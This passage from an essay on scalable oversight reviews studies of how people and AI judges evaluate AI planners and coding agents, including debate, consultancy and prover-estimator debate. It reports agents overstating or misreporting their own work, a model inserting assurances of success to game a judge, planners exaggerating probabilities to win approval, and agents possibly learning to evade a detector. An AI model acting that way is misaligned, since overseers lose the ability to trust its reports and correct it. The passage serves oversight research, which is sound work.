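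Automated judges can have the same effect. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe a model that learned to simulate how a computer environment responds to an agent. The model began inserting assurances of success into its output, which raised its scores from the judge without improving its accuracy. Some judges are harder to fool. In another study they cite, a fixed persuasive answer that contained no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons.

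None of these results shows that a model expected failure while it predicted success. The model may instead have learned to write what people and judges approve of, much as a search for the shortest convincing explanation can produce a false one. In either case, the reviewer may be given a convincing but false prediction.

The natural remedy is to score predictions against outcomes. Under the Brier score, a planner that believes the chance of success is p but states q expects a penalty of

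p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The planner can't change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when q = p. A planner that optimizes only its score should therefore state its real estimate.

A planner that also benefits from approval may not report the probability it believes. Suppose it believes the probability is 70%, and the reviewer requires about 83% to approve the plan. Reporting 83% adds only (0.833 − 0.70)² ≈ 0.018 to its expected penalty, so it will exaggerate if approval is worth more to it than that increase. Developers can give the score more weight, but to know how much is enough, they would have to know how much the planner gains from approval. It might be simpler to get the probabilities from a separate forecasting system that gains nothing whether or not the plan is approved.

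A planner that chooses what to predict can also build an excellent record on easy questions. In Washington, for example, it could have forecast by-products accurately without ever mentioning lead. The reviewer should therefore choose at least some of the questions, and someone other than the planner should measure the results.

### Reasons that did not produce the plan

Whether a sound reason was the planner's actual reason hardly matters when a reviewer is judging a single plan. It matters more when the reviewer uses the explanation to predict what the planner will do next. For example, a planner might say it chose a supplier for its delivery times when in fact it always takes the first name on its list. A reviewer who believes the explanation will wrongly expect the planner to switch if that supplier falls behind.

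Researchers have good reason to doubt that language models' explanations are faithful, meaning that they match what determined the answer. One common test adds a hint to a question and checks whether the model follows the hint without mentioning it. Another alters the model's written reasoning and checks whether its answer changes. If the answer stays the same, it may not have depended on the reasoning. Studies of both kinds have found unfaithful explanations. Reasoning written before the answer can be unfaithful, as can justifications added afterwards.

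An unfaithful explanation might still help people predict the model. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested this with 28 volunteers and explanations by GPT-4. Participants saw a yes-or-no question with the model's answer, and had to predict its answer to a related question. For example, the first question might be whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the second whether it could outrun a sports car. Participants made their predictions first without an explanation and then with one.

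| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence (scale of 1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Confidence rose by more than a point, while accuracy rose by about 15 correct predictions in 700. Practice may account for some of the extra confidence, because the explanations always came in the second phase. The abstract states that explanations "consistently improve" accuracy for both people and AI judges, but the results are less consistent across types of question. Accuracy rose from 76% to 82% when the second question added background facts, but it barely changed when other language models had written the second question, and in one case it fell from 56% to 54%.

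Participants' comments suggest that they did well when an explanation stated a rule that also settled the second question, and badly when it contained a vivid detail that the model didn't use. One participant read a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth describe such explanations as persuasive but not diagnostic.

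AI judges gained much more. Explanations raised a weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger judge's by about 15. This looks promising for weaker AI reviewers, but part of the gain may come from the judges being more willing to answer. They first had to decide whether they could infer the model's answer, and on one type of yes-or-no question the weaker judge was right only 40.5% of the time without an explanation, which is worse than guessing. Reasoning written before the answer was no more useful to the judges than a justification written afterwards.

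A reviewer can test a stated reason by changing the input it refers to and running the planner again. If the planner cites a six-week delivery time, the reviewer can change the figure to twelve weeks and see whether the planner still recommends the same supplier. The planner could also predict its new recommendation beforehand, and the reviewer could check that prediction. But a planner may give different answers to the same input, so one changed recommendation is weak evidence that the reason affected the choice. Also, if two reasons are each sufficient for a recommendation, removing only one won't change it. And passing the test shows only that a reason affected the recommendation, which is no evidence that the reason is a good one.

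### When the agent departs from the plan

Some people who supervise AI agents review the plan and assume that the work will match it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, and attribute this habit to five of them. One looked at the plan, asked for changes if necessary, and said of the rest, "I don't care what it does in between." Another had switched to detailed specifications because checking every step was too slow. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same large technology company, and most gave their agents small tasks, so the interviews can't show how common the habit is elsewhere.

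The assumption is only partly right. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 runs in which agents tried to fix real bugs in software. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, change the code, and test the change. The researchers scored each run on three measures, which all have a maximum of 1:

- phase compliance, the share of the planned phases that took place
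- order compliance, the share that first took place in the planned order
- phase fidelity, which falls when the agent adds kinds of work that weren't in the plan

The overall score is the cube root of their product. An agent that finds the code, changes it and submits the result without reproducing the bug or testing the change gets 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Its overall score is

(0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.63,

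so a moderately good score can conceal the absence of the only steps that would have caught a mistake.

Compliance varied between the four models. Devstral-small usually went through the phases in order but added work of its own. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug when the problem was easy. DeepSeek-R1 complied least. On a harder set of problems, compliance was 13% lower on average, although that comparison used only 31 problems.

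Some of the apparent compliance may have been habit. The agents still followed much of the standard sequence when they had no plan. When the researchers changed the plan so that reproducing the bug came after the code change, Devstral-small often reproduced it first anyway. An agent may therefore follow a familiar plan closely but depart from an unusual one, and unusual plans are probably the ones that most need review.

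Repeating the plan every five steps raised the success rates of all four models. But following the plan more strictly didn't always help. Each model had between 4 and 16 problems that it reliably solved only without a plan, often because the standard plan had led it to write a faulty test and then try to fix the resulting errors. All four are older or smaller models, so current models may behave differently.

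A reviewer can deal with this by approving limits along with the plan. For example, the agent might be free to choose the order in which it reads files, but need new approval to skip a test, exceed a budget or contact someone outside the organisation. Software that controls the agent's tools can enforce some of these limits without the agent's cooperation. But the software can't easily judge whether the agent ran a required test properly, and a list of limits won't cover every important departure from the plan.

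### Reports that an agent writes about its own work

The researchers supplied the plans in those runs. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, 2026) instead studied plans that agents stated themselves. Their data came from SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. They compared each stated plan with the software's automatic log of the agent's actions and with the agent's final report.

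On average, the agents abandoned 27.7% of the steps they had stated. This figure is approximate. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sorted actions into six broad types, such as reading and writing, so an agent that edited the wrong file would still count as having followed its plan. This could make the figure too low. But about a fifth of the "stated" steps in a sample they checked by hand weren't in the agent's text, which could make it too high. Developers were no more likely to change an agent's code later when the agent had strayed further from its plan, so departures weren't a sign of bad work.

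The final reports mentioned about one action in eleven. Most of the omissions are ordinary summarising, since the typical session had 59 actions and the typical report made four claims. But a reader of the report will usually not learn that the agent dropped a step. A language model that tried to reconstruct the log from the report alone recovered only about a fifth of it.

The study's researchers claim that reports drift towards the plan when the work departs from it. Where agents kept to their plans, the reports resembled the log, and where agents strayed furthest, the reports resembled the abandoned plan more than the log. Part of this pattern comes from how the researchers measured it. If the log contains every planned step in the right order, it also contains anything the report shares with the plan, so the report can't score as closer to the plan. The correlation of 0.55 therefore probably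 overstates the drift, although the reports closest to abandoned plans still deserve suspicion.

Yang and colleagues checked the claims in 435 reports from the same collection against the records of the work. In 162 reports (37.2%), they found at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't support. They also examined a separate set of claims that agents had retracted after users challenged them. Of the claims they could classify, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved.

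These agents had often done real work. One merged some code and passed 225 tests, but sent the result to the wrong place and reported "Done". Another reported that a new version of a service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had examined the old version. The passing tests and the health check would have given a reader who saw them reason to believe the reports.

Yang and colleagues recommend that an agent's report state which version of the work each claim concerns, how the agent checked it, where the record is and what remains unchecked. They also built an automatic detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares claims with the records. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. With only a simple request to find unfaithful claims, the same model found 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

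The detector still misses about one unfaithful claim in eight, and Yang and colleagues warn that agents trained against an imperfect detector might learn to evade it. The detector also can only compare a report with the records. For a plan with effects outside the computer, the log may show that the agent ordered a change of disinfectant, but someone will still have to measure the lead levels.

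## Whether an opposing case improves the reviewer's judgment

A planner seeking approval has little reason to point out its plan's flaws. A second AI system could point them out, giving the reviewer a case against the plan as well as for it. In the exam study, people accepted fewer wrong answers when one model wrote both sides than when they saw a one-sided explanation. Most research on the idea instead compares debate, in which two advisers argue for opposing answers, with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one.

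### How consultancy and debate work

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate. Judges had to answer a hard question about a short story they couldn't read. They saw two possible answers, one of them right. A consultancy session went like this:

1. The researchers picked one of the answers at random and told the consultant, who had read the story, to argue for it.
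2. The consultant made a case and could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine.
3. The judge replied with questions or doubts and gave a probability for each answer.
4. They kept taking turns until the judge ended the session. The judge's last probabilities were the verdict.

In a debate, two people who had read the story each defended one answer. They wrote their opening statements without seeing each other's, then replied in turn. Each could write half as much as a consultant, so judges read about the same amount per round in both set-ups. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, who proposed debate between AI systems in 2018, assumed that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If so, the debater with the right answer should usually win.

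A planner that explains its own plan is in much the same position as a consultant. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes this comparison for anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer. Because nobody tells a planner which plan to defend, plan review is closer to open consultancy, in which the adviser argues for the answer it prefers, than to assigned consultancy, in which researchers choose the answer.

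What counts as a good result depends on whether the consultant is assigned or open. A judge who always agrees with an assigned consultant is right half the time, so almost any useful help will beat that. With an open consultant, the same judge is right as often as the consultant is, which may be hard to improve on.

An open consultant doesn't necessarily argue for what it believes, either. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) recorded four models' views on moral dilemmas and other matters of opinion. They then described to each model a judge who probably disagreed with it, and let the model choose a side. The models tended to choose the judge's side over their own. A planner with information about its reviewer's preferences might likewise propose the plan that is easiest to get approved.

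### The first experiments

An early test, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), found no benefit and warned that debate could lower accuracy when judges have no strong incentive to abstain if unsure. Michael and colleagues got a better result with longer exchanges and skilled human debaters, mostly from a university debating team. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. When GPT-4 played the advisers, there was no difference between debate and consultancy.

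*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) did find that an opposing case helped when the advisers were AIs. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no adviser. For AI judges, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%. The researchers also made the advisers more persuasive, for example by having them write up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. This made AI judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies, because the consultants improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones. A planner trained to win approval could likewise improve more at defending bad plans than good ones.

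These experiments depended on quotations that the judge could trust. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues therefore added tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic, in which AI judges saw everything the debaters saw. Debate beat assigned consultancy on all nine tasks. But where the debaters had no hidden text to quote, judges did little or no better with a debate than when they answered alone.

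Kenton and colleagues also tested open consultancy, and found that judges were just as convinced by a consultant that had chosen the wrong answer as by one that had chosen the right one. Adding an opponent made judges slightly less accurate when the consultant was right and much more accurate when it was wrong. People who know little about a subject may also be as easily convinced of wrong answers as of right ones. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI arguments for true and false claims were equally persuasive to people with low confidence. Arguments for false claims were less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth, but a weak reviewer will seldom have that confidence.

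### A critic that is free to agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) is closer to plan review. It tested whether a weaker AI judge could tell if a stronger model's solution was correct. In the consultancy condition, the stronger model solved a problem and argued for its solution. In the debate condition, the same model also played a critic that read the solution and could agree or disagree with it. Both conditions were open, so neither role had to defend something it considered false.

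The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test. Each solution could be checked against tests or, for the puzzles, a hidden grid. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right solutions and recognising wrong ones. If half the solutions were right, a judge who approved everything would be 50% accurate but have a macro-F1 of 33%.

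| Stronger model and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | How often judges checked for themselves, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61%, 29% | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63%, 13% | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
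| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 points | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 points | 67%, 53% |

The last column comes from the researchers' review of transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict. The critic helped three of the five judges, lowering their false acceptance rates by 7 to 10 percentage points while hardly changing how often they rejected correct solutions. A plan reviewer needs this kind of improvement, whereas two-sided explanations in the exam study made judgments stricter overall. The size of the effect is less certain, since the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions.

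The two judges that did not improve had critics no better than they were at spotting wrong solutions. They also did less checking themselves when a critic was present, and tended to summarise its objections without testing them. The judges that improved did check, but their scores ended up within 3 points of the critic's, so their accuracy probably depended heavily on having a competent, honest critic.

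Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as those who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. On the programming tasks, adding a second adviser that argued for its own independent solution didn't improve judgments as much as the critic did, so extra computing power alone doesn't explain the gain. For reviewing plans, this suggests getting one good critique before running a long debate.

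Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and that they haven't shown the method works on open-ended tasks such as designing an experiment. A critic of a program can name an input that makes it fail, which the judge can then work through, but a critic of a water plan can seldom offer anything a reviewer could test at a desk.

### People and AI models as judges

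Claims about the world are harder to test in this way. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of statements about ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic airliners. One statement in each pair was true. Judges chose the one they thought was true, read an exchange and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played every adviser and argued for whichever statement the researchers assigned. The answers could in principle be checked, but the researchers wrote the statements themselves and no outside experts verified them.

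People who read a debate went from 41.3% correct to 57.6% (p = 0.028). People who questioned a single consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%, and became more confident. The comparison between the groups is weaker than it looks. The debate group happened to start below chance, which left more room to improve. Judging by the percentages, there were 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, so by a rough calculation the difference in final accuracy could be anything from 6 points in consultancy's favour to 24 in debate's.

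Two other groups read debates before discussing them with other people or with AI models. Including their verdicts from before the discussion, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59% across about 320 people. This is better evidence that debate helps, but these reviewers still got about two in five verdicts wrong.

The AI judges read the same kind of debates.

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
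|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among these models, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Nearly all the models were far more accurate than people, both before and after the debate, although the paper's title could suggest that people make better reviewers. The models probably knew many of the facts from their training, so a debate added little and could confuse them. An AI reviewer of a plan might be in the same position as these models or as the people, depending on whether it already knows the facts needed to judge the plan.

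To make the models' starting beliefs less accurate, Carro and colleagues told some judges to adopt a false general belief, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. After a debate, these judges' share of correct verdicts rose from 3.5% to 20.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro but fell from 13.1% to 8.1% for Claude Sonnet 4. The judges were playing a part, so their results are a poor guide to how a model would treat a false belief it actually held.

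The experiments also tested groups of reviewers. When several people read the same debate and voted separately, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Discussing the debate afterwards didn't improve it further. When three copies of one AI model had to reach agreement, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. The fall came mainly from groups in which two of the three copies had been told to adopt the true general belief. Those groups' accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. Discussion improved the accuracy of groups of seven AI judges drawn from five different models, from 58.3% to 64.3%. An organisation that wants several reviewers for a plan could start by collecting their verdicts separately, and shouldn't count copies of the same model as independent opinions.

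### Helping people judge an adviser that is usually right

The consultant in that experiment was wrong half the time. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) used open consultancy with an AI that was right 75% of the time, and told participants only that it was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine or surgery, and grammar or translation in Lojban, an invented language. They had known answers, but few participants had the expertise to work them out.

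In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions with the help of a chatbot running GPT-3.5. Half of them first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. Final accuracy was 73% with the opposing arguments and 69% without, which wasn't a significant difference. Participants would have scored 75% by accepting the model's answer every time.

The opposing arguments helped when the model was wrong (p < 0.001), and there was no sign that they hurt when it was right. Only a quarter of the model's answers were wrong, so if an overall difference of 4 points came entirely from those answers, it would amount to about 16 points on them. That would matter a lot to a reviewer who loses five times as much by accepting a bad plan. However, the researchers hadn't planned this comparison. They had planned a related test of whether the arguments helped people shift towards the model more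 selectively when it was right, but it found no clear effect.

The second study gave people much more time. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of questions that GPT-4 suggested looking into. The list didn't help. Accuracy was 73% with it and 74% without. Experts who reviewed the suggestions thought only about 40% were likely to be useful.

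More worryingly, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing the research, even when the answer was wrong. This happened even among people who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports one's existing beliefs. Participants may have become more confident in the conclusion each time they confirmed any claim in the answer. Ten people who never saw an AI answer also scored 73%.

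Reviewers could reduce this bias by recording their own expectations before they read the planner's case. They could also read the critique alongside the explanation, because people in the first study saw the opposing arguments before they had talked to the model. Neither precaution has much direct evidence. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published method that had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a leading AI model as the consultant. The later experiment by Carro and colleagues doesn't identify one either, because its consultants argued for assigned answers.

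### What a critic could add to a plan

A critic can name only the side effects it knows about or can discover. In the simplified water example, the planner knew that orthophosphate would put more phosphorus into the city's sewage but left this out. A critic built from the same model would also know this and have a reason to mention it. The reviewer could then decide whether the extra phosphorus mattered.

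The lead was a different problem, because if the planner's model had no link between chloramine and lead, a critic built from the same model would have none either. A second opinion would help only if it came from a person or system with different knowledge, such as a specialist in pipe corrosion. But if Jacobus was right that nothing in the literature predicted the effect, even a well-read critic in 2000 might have had no mechanism to offer.

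That critic could still have objected that nobody had run the new water through old lead pipes, which would have shown the reviewer what test to ask for. Most of the debate experiments couldn't measure this benefit because the judge couldn't ask for new evidence.

A critic with the same gaps as the planner can still be useful. Suppose, for example, that 80 of 100 plans are good. Of the 20 bad plans, 10 have flaws the critic can see, and 10 have flaws missing from both its model and the planner's. The critic objects to the 10 plans whose flaws it can see and mistakenly objects to 8 good ones. A reviewer who follows its advice approves 72 good plans and 10 bad ones.

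| What the reviewer does | Good plans rejected | Bad plans accepted | Total penalty (5 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Rejects everything | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Follows the critic | 8 | 10 | 58 |

A plan that the critic accepts has an 88% chance of being good, which is above the 5 in 6 needed for approval. But the critic's agreement makes the reviewer more confident in the 10 bad plans whose flaws neither system can detect. The Washington plan would have been one of them. A critic that reports no objections should therefore list what it examined, so that the reviewer doesn't mistake its silence about lead for a finding that the plan poses no lead risk.

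This example assumes that the critic is free to agree. If it must oppose every plan, the reviewer learns nothing from the fact that it objects, and only the content of the objection can help. A critic that is free to agree gives the reviewer more information, but it may be too lenient with a planner built from the same model. Training the critic to win arguments may also teach it to exploit the reviewer's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues cite research from 2026 in which training debaters against a weaker AI judge had this effect, though it also raised accuracy on mathematics problems.

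The order of the statements may also affect the reviewer's judgment. In the 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues, AI judges favoured whichever debater spoke second in each round. A planner that always speaks after the critic could therefore gain an advantage unrelated to the plan.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Debate can also fail when the critic is honest and knows that something is wrong. Suppose a planner argues in 20 steps that lead levels will stay low. One step is false, but neither the planner nor the critic can tell which. The critic can say that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a critic facing a sound argument could say the same. If the critic has to pick one step for the judge to examine, it has only a 1 in 20 chance of picking the false one.

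Beth Barnes described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. A debater can easily produce a long argument whose flaw may take an enormous amount of work to find. Trusting arguments that survive this kind of challenge can let bad ones win, but distrusting all long arguments will make good ones lose. This was less of a risk with the problems that Elasky and colleagues used, because a single failed test shows that a program is wrong.

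Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 as a reply. The prover, here the planner, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The estimator, here the critic, gives a probability that each is true. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it considers too high or too low, and the two repeat the process on that claim until they reach something the judge can decide. The estimator only has to give probabilities that the prover can't reliably improve on; it doesn't have to find the flaw.

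A simplified version of the scoring shows why this helps. Let the estimator give each of the 20 steps a 95% chance of being true. The prover picks a step and bets on it at those odds, gaining 5 points if the step is true and losing 95 if it is false. A prover that doesn't know which step is false will pick a true one 19 times out of 20, so over 20 such bets it can expect

19 × 5 − 1 × 95 = 0.

The prover gains nothing by claiming that the estimates are too low. If all 20 steps were true, it would gain 5 points every time, and the estimator would have to raise its probabilities to stop losing points. The scoring therefore distinguishes a sound argument from a flawed one even though nobody has located the flaw. If the steps are independent and the conclusion needs all of them, estimates of 95% imply that the conclusion has only a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, probability of being true.

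The method's guarantee covers only arguments whose conclusions don't change much when the probabilities of their steps change slightly. An argument with 20 necessary steps isn't covered, because lowering the probability of each step from 100% to 95% takes the conclusion from certain to unlikely. A planner would need an argument less sensitive to such changes, such as a report of three independent trials in old lead pipes, any one of which would be enough to show that lead stays low. If each trial had a 95% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one was sound would be 99.99%.

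The estimator also needs sensible probabilities, and in Washington both sides could have been confidently wrong. The argument that lead would stay low might have included a step about the crust inside the pipes, and the standard understanding of that crust was probably wrong. An estimator that relied on the same literature might have given that step a probability of 99%. The prover would have had no reason to dispute the figure, so the debate would have moved on to another step.
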